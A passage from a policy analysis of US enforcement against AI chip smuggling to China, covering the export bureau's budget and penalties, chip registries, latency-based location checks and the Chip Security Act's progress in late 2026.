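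The bureau's staff shortage makes the count even harder to interpret. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told Congress in July that enforcement officials have "more cases and leads than they can handle". If so, the number of cases depends mainly on how many agents and prosecutors there are. Smuggling could double without more arrests, and hiring agents would increase arrests even if smuggling fell. Peters added that violators exploit the bureau's limited numbers by diverting more. Both officials were asking for money, but their account fits the long delays before charges.

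The delays also mean that the 2026 cases are mostly evidence about smuggling from 2023 to 2025, and conditions have changed since. In April 2025 Washington began requiring licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and it lifted the restriction in July. The Financial Times reported more than $1 billion of smuggling in those months. Since January 2026 some Chinese buyers have been able to apply for the more powerful H200 legally, which should reduce demand for smuggled ones. Epoch AI also suggests that breaking up several large networks may have reduced smuggling. Prosecutors could therefore announce a record number of cases in 2027 even if smuggling had already declined.

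Random inspections would be the best way to measure smuggling separately from enforcement effort. Officials usually visit buyers they already suspect, so a high failure rate mainly shows that they chose well. If they picked 200 foreign installations at random and found chips missing at ten, they could estimate that between about 3% and 9% of all such sites were missing chips. Repeating this every year would show a trend that did not depend on the number of agents, as long as the inspectors could tell a working server from a replica.

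Black-market prices would also help in judging whether enforcement is working. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. If that premium rose along with arrests while demand stayed about the same, enforcement would probably be making chips scarcer. A falling premium would suggest that many chips were still getting through, or that buyers had found a legal alternative.

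Officials could also compare two independently compiled lists of smuggling networks, such as one from American investigations and one from traders in China. If the first list had 20 networks, the second had 15 and five were on both, investigators had found a third of the networks the traders knew about. If those 20 were also a third of all networks, there would be about 60 in total. This estimate would be too low if the same well-known networks tend to appear on both lists, but it would still be a better basis for a detection rate than studies of tax evasion.

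For each closed case, the bureau already knows when the first shipment left, when officials first suspected something, and whether the first lead came from a tip, a company, a bank or a customs record. It could publish this information in aggregate each year, along with the number of leads nobody had time to pursue, without identifying informants or exposing open investigations.

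## The bureau's enforcement budget and penalties, and whether to raise them

In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, asked Congress for 370 more enforcement posts. The administration wants to nearly double the bureau's budget and argues that agents bring in more money than they cost. It is also open to higher fines for breaking export rules. Members of both parties support a bigger budget, but some doubt that a staff shortage is the main reason chips keep reaching China.

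### The 2027 request

The administration requested $450 million for the bureau in fiscal 2027, up from $235 million. Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the enforcement unit's share would rise from $122 million to $301 million. The unit would grow from 299 posts to 669, and its staff stationed abroad from 25 officials to 65.

Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) lists 290 agents and 23 support specialists, at a cost of nearly $152 million. Another 57 people would generate leads and help prosecute cases, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026). These positions total 370, so the 40 extra officials abroad are probably among the 290 agents.

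Some of the money has little to do with chips. About $20 million and 40 posts would go to investigations under Section 232, a law that lets the president put tariffs on imports for national security reasons. The licensing unit would get $11.7 million for 38 engineers and technical experts, mainly to support enforcement cases. *More Guards, No Guides* (2026), by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, finds no plan in the request to reduce the licensing backlog.

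The table combines figures from Kessler, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026*, and mid-2025 press reports on officers abroad.

| Budget | Whole bureau | Enforcement unit | Enforcement posts | Officials abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, enacted | $191 million | $87 million | 247 | 11 or 12 |
| 2026, requested | $303 million | $192 million | 473 | 30 |
| 2026, enacted | $235 million | $122 million | 299 | 25 |
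| 2027, requested | $450 million | $301 million | 669 | 65 |

The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* provides the full $450 million, even though it would cut the Commerce Department as a whole by 8.8%. The Senate draft provides $414.2 million, 76% more than in 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*.

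The bureau can't spend either sum yet because, like NIST, it depends on the stopgap law that expires on 11 December. On 8 December, *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open* (House Appropriations Committee, 2026) announced full-year funding for two other areas of government, but not for Commerce. The measure's text, *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would extend the stopgap to 19 March 2027. Unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress meets in January, so the incoming Democratic majorities would have to start the Commerce bill again. If they approved the full request in March, the bureau would have about six months left in the fiscal year to spend the increase.

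### From funded posts to working agents

The administration has changed its mind about the bureau before. Axios' *Tech group pushes back on Trump BIS budget cuts* (2025) reported Senator Patty Murray's estimate that the administration was cutting more than 10% of the bureau's budget in March 2025. Two months later, the administration asked for $303 million for fiscal 2026. Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025) reported that a House committee bill matched that request. The law Trump signed in January 2026 provided $235 million, which gave the bureau 39% of the increase he had asked for. The enforcement unit gained 52 posts instead of 226.

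The bureau has not said publicly how many of the unit's 299 posts it has filled. It was hiring in the spring, according to Gibson Dunn's *Matt Axelrod Speaks to GIR About BIS Hiring Spree* (2026). In July Senator Elizabeth Warren asked how many employees had left since January 2025 and how many the bureau had replaced (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), but no answer has become public.

By a rough estimate, nearly a third of the bureau's posts may have been empty in the spring. The 2027 request covers 1,077 posts, 448 of them new, so the bureau already has about 629. Personnel data in Bloomberg's April investigation showed a fall of 101 people, or 19%, which implies that about 430 remained. The 2026 money had arrived only in January, so the bureau has probably filled some of the vacancies since. But if many remain, funding 448 more posts would add fewer than 448 people in the first year.

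The bureau should not have trouble finding applicants for the agents' jobs. A former senior agent, quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Larger BIS Budget Would Mean More Outreach, Enforcement* (2025), expected "thousands" if it advertised. Training new agents and finding experienced people to supervise them will take longer. The GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the bureau's funding roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024, while its funded posts rose from 403 to 585. The GAO told the Commerce Department to plan its workforce over the long term, and the department agreed. Such a plan matters more if the budget nearly doubles again in a single year.

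There is good evidence that the existing agents are overworked. In its 2026 request, the bureau reported an average of 26 cases and 19 further leads per agent, far more than at comparable agencies. The former agent said that most field offices had 10 to 12 agents and covered several states.

### Officers abroad and old computers

The bureau's export control officers live abroad, work with local authorities and carry out end-use checks, which confirm that an exported item is where the exporter said it would be and is being used as promised. In June 2025, one officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia, according to *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* (Dorsey, 2025), a commentary from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Three months earlier, Axios cited reports that only two officers covered all of China.

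Both accounts came before the 2026 budget increase, so they may no longer be true. That June, Kessler told lawmakers that the bureau had 12 officers abroad (Axios), and a year later he said it had 25. The second figure could include funded posts rather than only officers already abroad, and his prepared testimony did not break it down by country. A House bill from July 2025 would have required at least 20 officers, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Bill Would Add Export Control Officers at BIS* (2025). It noted that dozens of countries had no officer assigned.

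Increasing the number of officers from 25 to 65 would make the most difference in Southeast Asia, where several of the alleged smuggling routes ran. But the replica servers in the Super Micro case suggest that new officers would also need technical training.

Dorsey's account of the bureau's computers, also from June 2025, describes systems built in 2006 and 2008 that had received some updates but could not handle the number of licence applications. The fiscal 2025 budget had proposed an extra $122,000 to develop and replace them, about enough to employ one person. It also proposed tools to alert analysts to suspicious export patterns.

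The 2026 request's only two increases were for enforcement staff and engineers, with no separate increase for computers. But Peters (2026), in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, promised Congress that the bureau would put some of its new resources into "advanced analytics". Better software could save agents much work by comparing orders, shipping records and company ownership. An office that already has too many leads would gain more from software that ranks them than from software that only generates more leads.

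### How civil penalties work

The bureau can impose a civil penalty without a criminal trial, and it generally does not have to prove that a company meant to break the rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties* gives the maximum for each violation as $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is larger. For a sale worth V dollars, the maximum is therefore:

maximum fine = the larger of $374,474 and 2 × V

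A company that illegally sold $50,000 of goods could be fined $374,474, more than seven times the value of the sale. If a sale is worth more than about $187,000, the fine can be twice that value, so a $300 million sale could bring a fine of $600 million.

A criminal conviction carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. An export ban may hurt a large company more than a fine.

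The bureau's largest recent civil cases involved chipmaking equipment and chip design software, not AI chips. In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, agreed to pay $252 million for illegally exporting some to a company on the Entity List. Peters told Congress that this was the legal maximum, which implies that the shipments were worth about $126 million. The company also agreed to two annual audits and further staff training, and the employees responsible no longer work there, according to Torres Trade Law. Cadence Design Systems paid a $95 million civil penalty for exporting chip design software to listed companies. Both cases matter for AI because China needs such equipment and software to make its own advanced chips, but they provide little evidence about whether officials are catching people who smuggle Nvidia chips.

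### Whether to raise the maximum

Whether a fine of twice the value of the sale is enough to deter a smuggler depends on how likely the smuggler is to pay it. Suppose a smuggler buys chips for V dollars and resells them for 1.5 times as much, the lower end of Epoch AI's range for black-market prices. The profit before costs is half of V. If the fine is twice V, the expected fine exceeds the profit only when the chance of paying it is above 25%. If the fine is four times V, that threshold falls to 12.5%.

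Epoch AI's estimated detection rate for chip smuggling is also 25%, but detection often doesn't lead to a fine. On these figures, the current maximum fine alone is too low to deter a smuggler. Raising it would not help much against small front companies, which could never pay hundreds of millions of dollars. The owners of these companies have more to fear from prison and seizure of the chips. Higher fines would mostly influence companies with money to lose, such as chip designers and server makers. That could still reduce smuggling, because these companies can refuse suspicious orders.

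Representative Keith Self, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill in November 2025 to raise the maximum fine to $1.2 million or four times the value of the sale (Office of Congressman Keith Self's *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement* (2025)). Under the bill, a $50,000 sale could bring a fine of $1.2 million, and a $300 million sale could bring a fine of $1.2 billion.

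Peters also wants tougher penalties, and has pointed out that the law on arms exports allows about $1.2 million per violation. That comparison matters only for small sales, because the existing limit of twice the value passes $1.2 million once a sale is worth more than $600,000, a little more than the price of two of the servers in the case against Greg Lui. For large shipments of chips, the proposed change from twice to four times the value matters much more.

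*BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026) reports that Peters supports another proposal, which would give the government ten years instead of five to bring a case. This would match a 2024 change to economic sanctions law and let overworked investigators return to older cases, although by then the buyer would have already gotten most of the use out of the chips.

CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* points out that companies have reason to complain that fines are rising while official advice is getting harder to obtain. Sheppard Mullin cites reports that managers told licensing officers not to discuss cases informally with applicants. The bureau can set lower fines for honest mistakes, but helping companies avoid those mistakes would be better. It could use a few dozen of the proposed new posts to answer exporters' questions without much loss to investigations.

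### Whether enforcement pays for itself

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that enforcement agents "bring between 3 and 10 times their cost in fines annually", as Sheppard Mullin reports. Peters's figures for fiscal 2025 support the lower end of this range. The enforcement unit's budget was $87 million. Its cases produced $192 million in criminal and civil penalties, more than $81 million in forfeitures (money or property that courts take from offenders) and $5 million in restitution. That comes to $278 million, or 3.2 times the unit's budget.

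However, the total depends heavily on a few large cases. Without the Cadence penalty, which the bureau announced in July 2025, the ratio falls to about 2.1. In 2024, by Kessler's count, the bureau imposed $16 million in penalties, while the enforcement unit's budget was $86 million. Sheppard Mullin counts more than $258 million in civil penalties over the first six and a half months of fiscal 2026. Applied Materials accounts for $252 million of that, and all the other cases for about $6 million.

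Kessler also said that penalties reached $324 million in 2025, while Peters reported $192 million. Kessler did not say whether he meant the fiscal year, which ended in September, or the calendar year. A difference in period alone cannot explain the gap, because the bureau imposed very little in civil penalties between October and December 2025. Kessler probably included forfeitures and restitution, which would bring Peters's total to $278 million. The remaining $46 million could have come from criminal cases that ended after September, but neither official listed the cases behind his total.

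Even the 3.2 ratio differs from a normal return on investment, because the fines go to the Treasury and Congress must still fund the bureau each year. The $87 million also excludes what the Justice Department and the FBI spent on the same cases. Past cases may be a poor guide to what extra agents would bring in. To keep the same ratio on a budget of $301 million, the unit would have to bring in about $960 million a year in fines, nearly four times the Applied Materials settlement.

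Revenue is also a poor measure of success, because an enforcement unit that deterred every violation would collect nothing. If Congress expected agents to cover their costs, the agents would have a reason to pursue companies that can pay large fines and neglect smugglers who can't. Stopping a shipment of 50 H200s may do more for national security than fining a company over an old paperwork error, but it brings in less money.

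A better test is the cost of keeping one more chip out of China. Epoch AI's central estimate is that the equivalent of about 330,000 H100 chips is smuggled there each year. If the extra $179 million for enforcement stopped a tenth of that, it would cost about $5,400 per H100-equivalent. That would be good value, since the servers in the Lui case cost around $35,000 per chip, assuming eight chips in each. If the increase stopped only 1% of smuggling, the cost would be about $54,000 per chip. Nobody has good evidence on which result is more likely.

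### The argument over stronger controls

In April the advocacy group ARI (2026) published a letter urging Congress to fund the increase in full. Its supporters and the Heritage Foundation disagree on many other issues, but they agree that rules need people to enforce them. When honest companies obey a rule and smugglers ignore it, American firms lose sales and China still gets the chips, a bad result even for those who want fewer controls.

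Some companies and experts think the controls are a mistake. They argue that the rules cut American firms off from a huge market and encourage innovation in China, Axios reported in June 2025. Better enforcement could make this worse. Chinese companies that can get smuggled Nvidia chips have less need for Chinese ones, so stopping the smuggling would give Chinese chip makers more customers.

Supporters can reply that China was trying to become self-sufficient in chips long before the American controls of 2022. Buyers are also willing to pay a large premium for smuggled chips, which suggests that Chinese alternatives aren't yet good or plentiful enough. In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that banned Nvidia chips had doubled in price on China's black market, according to the reading list in Compliance Podcast Network's *Red Flags Rising* (2026). The increase is some evidence that the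 controls or their enforcement are making chips scarcer, although growing demand for AI could also have raised the price.

The controls could therefore delay China now and still strengthen its chip industry later. How much that matters depends on whether the United States uses the time to move ahead. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a Democrat, supported a larger budget for the bureau in 2025 but objected to the administration's plan to cut research at the same time. "We can't just slow China down," she said. The administration's budget request that year would have cut the National Science Foundation's chip research by 54%.

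Stronger enforcement causes only some of the lost sales. A company that already obeys the rules has given up illegal sales, and it gains if agents stop less careful rivals. Such a company often loses more by waiting for permission to make legal sales. The average licence decision took 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023, according to Warren's letter. The 2027 request would do little to shorten the wait.

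More inspectors could also irritate allied governments, which may resent American officials policing businesses on their territory. *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (Timura and Toussaint, 2026) describes how the administration has begun to use export controls in diplomatic bargaining, which makes it harder to present them purely as a security measure. In July Warren asked whether the bureau had restricted its staff from discussing controls with trading partners. If it has, new officers abroad would have trouble doing their jobs. But an officer who knows the local customs service can make the controls less intrusive, because the alternative may be to require a licence for every advanced chip sent to the country.

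### Too few agents, or too little political will

Warren's letter makes the strongest argument that the bureau's problem is political. The bureau added no companies to the Entity List between 9 October 2025 and late July 2026, though it had added 465 entries in 2023. Reuters reported in June that the government was holding off on blacklisting more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks. The bureau also suspended its rule on affiliates of listed companies.

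In an earlier letter, Warren described a loophole the administration created by refusing to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule (Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026)). The controls on chip factories relied on that rule's worldwide licence requirement. Once the bureau stopped enforcing it, a factory could again make chips for a front company in a third country. Hiring agents could not have fixed this, because agents can't enforce a requirement their own leaders have set aside.

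Kessler replied in July, "I do not think that more regulation equates to more national security", and asked Congress to judge the bureau by its enforcement. This is a reasonable objection to judging the bureau by the number of rules it issues, since unnecessary rules burden exporters without any benefit. It is a weaker defence of the bureau's record on the Entity List, which is itself an enforcement tool. The November 2026 rule partly addressed Warren's complaint about factories, but it came more than a year after the loophole opened.

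Officials may have had reasons for not listing the companies, such as weak evidence or a wish to keep talking to Beijing. A president is entitled to weigh trade negotiations against export controls. But if negotiations were the reason, the bureau's staff shortage had little to do with the decision. Adding a company to a list takes far less work than inspecting its data centres, especially after officials have gathered the evidence.

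*Howard Lutnick's Nvidia testimony* (Mollman, 2026) reports that lawmakers from both parties want to know why the Commerce Department took so long to blacklist Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company. Tom Cotton, the Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that something had gone "badly wrong" inside the department. The White House says Trump has complete confidence in Lutnick, who is due to answer senators' questions under oath on 17 December (Stanciuc, 2026, *Lutnick looks forward to 'clearing the air' on Nvidia on 17 December*).

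His answers could help show whether investigators lacked the time to finish the case or had the evidence and could not get a decision. A lack of time would strengthen the argument for more agents. If they could not get a decision, the $450 million budget would not solve that problem, though the bureau would still need people to investigate other cases.

Some lawmakers have suggested withholding money from the Commerce Department. That might put pressure on Commerce Secretary Lutnick, but it could also delay hiring in the unit that investigates smuggling. Congress could instead require him to explain each decision not to list a company that the bureau's staff had recommended listing, within 90 days and in a classified letter if necessary. Lawmakers could then see which delays came from a lack of evidence and which were political, and the bureau would need hardly any extra staff to comply.

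## Tracking chips after export: location checks and the Chip Security Act

Even with twice as many agents, the bureau would have trouble finding a chip once the seller has shipped it. Congress may soon order a different approach. The annual defence bill, whose text negotiators released on 8 December 2026, includes language from the Chip Security Act, a proposal to make exporters verify where their advanced AI chips are. One way is to send the chip a message over the internet and time the reply, because a fast reply can only come from nearby.

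### How a government loses sight of a chip

American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but factories in other countries make them, so a chip may reach its buyer without ever passing through American customs. The designer often doesn't deal with the final user either, and each sale between them gives somebody a chance to divert the chip. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), interviewed about a CSET study in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), says a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the final user.

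AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. Nvidia had little commercial reason to trace its chips further down the supply chain, and Caro (2026) argues in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* that Nvidia grew rich without knowing where they went.

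Officials can track a shipment they already suspect. In August 2025 Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some high-risk shipments of chips, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). But officials have to pick the right shipment before it leaves, and a tracker in the packaging is no use after the buyer unpacks the servers.

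### Visiting the chips

In an end-use check, officials inspect the goods on site and can learn things that no location signal can show, such as whether the company does any real business at the address. But a visit requires the host government's cooperation and an officer close enough to make the trip.

The bureau's annual reports normally give the number of end-use checks, but by April 2026 it had not published its reports for 2024 or 2025. No public figure appears to exist for the share of checks that concern AI chips. Without those two numbers, Congress can't tell how likely a foreign data centre is to get a visit.

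How much notice buyers get matters as much as the number of visits. A buyer that knows when inspectors are coming can borrow servers or set up fake ones, as allegedly happened in the Super Micro case. Visits at unpredictable times and with short notice would make that harder. The bureau could also choose some sites at random, so that even a buyer with perfect paperwork might be inspected.

### Keeping a register of owners

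A chip registry would work like a car registry. The maker would enter each chip's serial number, first owner and location, and every later owner would have to report when it is sold, moved or broken. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends combining a central registry with technical location checks.

A registry would have helped with Megaspeed, which reportedly imported about 50,000 more Nvidia chips than Nvidia counted at Megaspeed's sites. Officials could have asked for the chips by serial number and identified the last registered owner of any that turned up in China.

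By itself, however, a registry only records what owners choose to report. A smuggler can leave chips registered to a warehouse in Malaysia after moving them elsewhere. Honest owners would make mistakes too, since data centres constantly replace faulty parts. A registry is therefore most useful as a list of which chips inspectors should find and which should respond to a location check.

### Timing a chip's reply

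The check begins when a trusted server in a known place sends the chip a signed challenge containing a new random number. The signature lets the chip confirm that the challenge is genuine. The chip then signs the number with its own secret key and sends it back. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance.

The server measures the time between sending the challenge and receiving the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, and the message has to travel both ways. If the round trip takes t milliseconds, the distance d to the chip is therefore limited:

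d ≤ 200 × t ÷ 2 = 100 × t kilometres

If a reply takes 4 milliseconds over fibre, the chip is within 400 km of the server. Microwave and satellite links can be up to 1.5 times as fast as fibre, so a cautious official would use 600 km. For a server in Singapore, either limit rules out China, because the nearest large Chinese territory, the island of Hainan, is nearly 2,000 km away. A reply from there over fibre would take about 20 milliseconds.

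A slow reply doesn't show that a chip is far away, because networks add delay. Data may take an indirect route or wait in a queue, so a chip in Kuala Lumpur could take 25 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore, long enough that it might be in China. The server can repeat the test and keep the fastest result, since delays vary but no reply can travel faster than light.

A second server can provide evidence that a suspect chip has been moved. If the chip that should be in Kuala Lumpur replies to a server in Hong Kong within 2 milliseconds, it is within 200 km of Hong Kong over fibre, so somebody has moved it. Smugglers can avoid this by keeping the chip offline or delaying its replies, but the chip will then also fail the test from Singapore.

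The method works less well near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a server there could show that a chip was outside China only if the chip replied within about 1.4 milliseconds. The method also can't distinguish a chip in Singapore from one in the neighbouring Malaysian state of Johor, which matters when a licence covers only one country.

Satellite positioning is more precise than measuring response times but less suitable. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, GPS signals are weak inside data centres, and IAPS considers response times harder to fake. Someone who controls the building can imitate a satellite signal but can't make a message from Shenzhen reach Singapore faster than light.

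### What the method needs, and how it can fail

A location check needs a secure key in each chip, a network of servers near the main data centres, and people to act when a chip fails the check. Many existing chips could support these checks after a software update. IAPS estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. A separate brief, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, describes the method as practical too. It draws on interviews with seven professors, who did not write the brief and may not share its views.

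The key is the most obvious weak point. A smuggler who extracted it could answer location checks from an approved location while the chip worked in China. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes identifying a chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests, but they have not shown that it would work across hundreds of thousands of chips as the hardware ages.

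The check can also fail if an attacker takes over a trusted server or tampers with the chip's software. These attacks take skill and money, so the method can still catch careless smugglers and raise costs for the rest. A more ordinary problem is that a chip may not reply. A smuggler may have disconnected it, but it may also be in storage, under repair or in a data centre that its owner keeps offline for security.

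A location check can't detect a Chinese company that rents a chip in an approved data centre, because the chip hasn't moved.

### How the methods compare

The CSET team judged five kinds of location check on whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The team reviewed visits, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory software, and technical methods that locate the chip, such as timing its replies. Only visits and timed replies met all four standards, and the others fell short on security. In a video inspection, for example, a buyer can point the camera at somebody else's chips.

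The team simulated more than 10 million scenarios and found that timed replies always detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections. The many different assumptions tested strengthen the result, but all the scenarios came from the same model. A simulation can't show how often real chips would fail the test for innocent reasons or how hard professional smugglers would work to beat it.

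Tavenner reports that the team still considers timed replies seriously limited and wants to supplement them with physical inspections, especially to follow up suspicious results. That seems right, since timed replies can clear most chips with little effort and the few that remain are better investigated in person.

### Nvidia's own location software

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets data centre owners monitor their chips and can show which country the chips are in. At the time, Nvidia would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

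A year later the company was promoting it for that purpose. On 30 November 2026, the day before Jensen Huang was questioned in the House, Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the records feed into the bureau's audits and the software covers more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia also promised to keep checking customers' sites after shipment.

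That is a real test of the idea, but a small one compared with the roughly one million chips Nvidia legally delivered to China alone in 2024. Until the new requirement, customers could also choose whether to use the software, and smugglers had good reason not to.

The requirement closes part of this gap. It would cover a rental company such as Megaspeed, and Nvidia could ask at once why tens of thousands of chips were not reporting. But a buyer that claims to want the servers for itself, like the one in the Super Micro case, would not have to install the software.

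Nvidia has not published how many chips failed to report, how many of those it investigated or whether it found any smuggling. No one appears to have published an independent field test of Fleet Intelligence either. The 100,000 figure therefore shows that location software can run on many chips whose owners cooperate, but not that it works against an owner who wants to cheat.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

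Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in the House. It covers advanced AI chips and computers that contain them. Cotton's original bill gave exporters 180 days to equip their products with location verification. Exporters would also have had to tell the Commerce Department if a product was diverted, tampered with, or found somewhere its licence did not allow, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*.

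Later versions gave companies more time and more choices. House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), from July that year, lists four kinds of "chip security mechanism":

- regular audits or inventories at the approved site
- regular certifications by an American company that it can account for all its chips, if the commerce secretary finds that it keeps them under secure control
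- timed replies to a trusted server
- other methods that the secretary approves

A version from August 2025, which lawmakers proposed for the previous defence bill, extended the deadline to one year (House Rules Committee (2025)). The House Foreign Affairs Committee kept the one-year deadline when it approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges. (The tally comes from wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*.)

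The committee's text requires a mechanism that can reliably show whether somebody has illegally diverted a chip, "to the maximum extent practicable" and with techniques feasible when the Act becomes law. The bill also requires Commerce to study further security methods, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*.

The changes address some of industry's objections but make the law's effect much harder to predict. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, reads the committee's text as letting the Commerce Department choose the method. Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* says the companies would choose. Both could be right, because Commerce will write the rule and could let each company choose. If Commerce accepts certifications without checking them, the Act could produce a lot of paperwork and few new leads. CSET's better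 proposal is to let companies use any method that meets its four standards. For now, only a visit or a timed reply does.

Rehman, who is not a lawyer, also points out that the committee's text asks for "periodic" audits rather than random ones. A company could meet that standard with an annual visit that the buyer knows about months ahead. Commerce could fix this in its rule without going back to Congress.

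The requirement would apply to chips that companies export or transfer after the deadline. It would do little about chips already smuggled into China, unless Nvidia could persuade their owners to install an update, which is unlikely.

### Its status in December 2026

In July 2026 senators planned to attach the Act to the annual defence bill with two other measures, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). One, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The other, the MATCH Act, deals with chipmaking equipment. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the plan needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

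Five days later, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that House and Senate negotiators had agreed. *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (Hindustan Times, 2026) confirms that the text takes language from all three chip bills. The House could vote as early as that week, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026).

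The Act is not yet law, but its chances are good. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, and few members will vote against military pay and weapons because of a rule on chip locations. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), former representative Todd Tiahrt called for a "clean" bill without the chip measures, arguing that they would harm the American AI chip industry.

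### Whether the technology is ready

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, says that when he discussed the technical details with Nvidia's own representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays the remark from an MIT Technology Review interview.

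Foster wants the bill to pass and has nothing in writing from Nvidia, which did not respond to requests for comment. But Fleet Intelligence supports his account, because Nvidia can hardly call location checks infeasible when it requires its foreign cloud customers to prove where their chips are. The association has a stronger case when it calls the method untested. Nobody has publicly shown that it works against determined smugglers, and a year is a short time to find out.

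Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* rejects real-time tracking as unworkable at scale because chips sit inside servers and behind several layers of other companies' equipment. Timed replies don't need to run in real time. One good reply a week would usually be enough, because moving a large server cluster to another country takes days or weeks.

### Security holes and foreign trust

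Nvidia has warned that hidden controls in chips would give hackers and hostile governments something to exploit. Critics compare the proposal to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device that the American government could unlock. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Act, replies that the bill does not let officials require a kill switch or make a chip stop working outside an approved area. Companies would hold the location data and report only credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

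This reply answers the Clipper comparison well, because a chip that signs a random number reveals roughly where it is but nothing about the work it is doing. Some risks remain, since software that answers outside messages can contain flaws, and some data centres deliberately block such traffic. Commerce could reduce these risks by letting independent researchers examine the code and by accepting site visits in place of location checks at data centres that stay offline.

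Foreign buyers may distrust the chips even if the code is sound. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, citing American proposals to track chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A year later, Beijing denounced the three chip bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

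Beijing has its own reasons to discourage the purchase of American chips, so its complaints are weak evidence of what other buyers think. The views of the Gulf states and Southeast Asian cloud companies matter more. These buyers might resent having to prove where their chips are, but many would probably prefer an automatic check to a long wait for a licence. The CAIS Action Fund argues that location checks would let the bureau approve more exports. That will happen only if the bureau loosens or speeds up licensing for buyers whose chips pass, which the Act's supporters hope for but cannot promise.

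### How many people the alerts would need

Supporters hope that technology can make up for a shortage of inspectors. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks, among other questions, whether embedded controls can replace enforcement staff. A rough calculation suggests they can only if false alarms are rare.

Suppose two million chips abroad are subject to timed checks, in 250,000 servers of eight chips each. If 1% of the servers fail for innocent reasons each year, the checks will produce 2,500 alerts. If the companies can explain 80% of them, 500 will reach the bureau. At 40 hours of desk work per alert, the bureau would need about 11 people working 1,800 hours a year. If a quarter of these alerts also need a visit by two officials, and each visit takes a week including travel, that adds five or six people. Another four agents could handle 50 serious criminal cases, at about 13 cases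 per agent, half the present average. The total is about 20 people.

If 5% of the servers fail instead, desk work and visits alone take more than 80 people, and the total approaches 90. The same number of people, working in teams of two, could visit 2,000 sites a year without any location technology. All these inputs are guesses, but they suggest that the false alarm rate matters more than the price of the servers that send the challenges. A new enforcement post costs about $485,000 a year, based on the administration's figures for the 2027 request. Twenty would cost nearly $10 million a year, while IAPS expects the technology to cost less than $1 million over several years.

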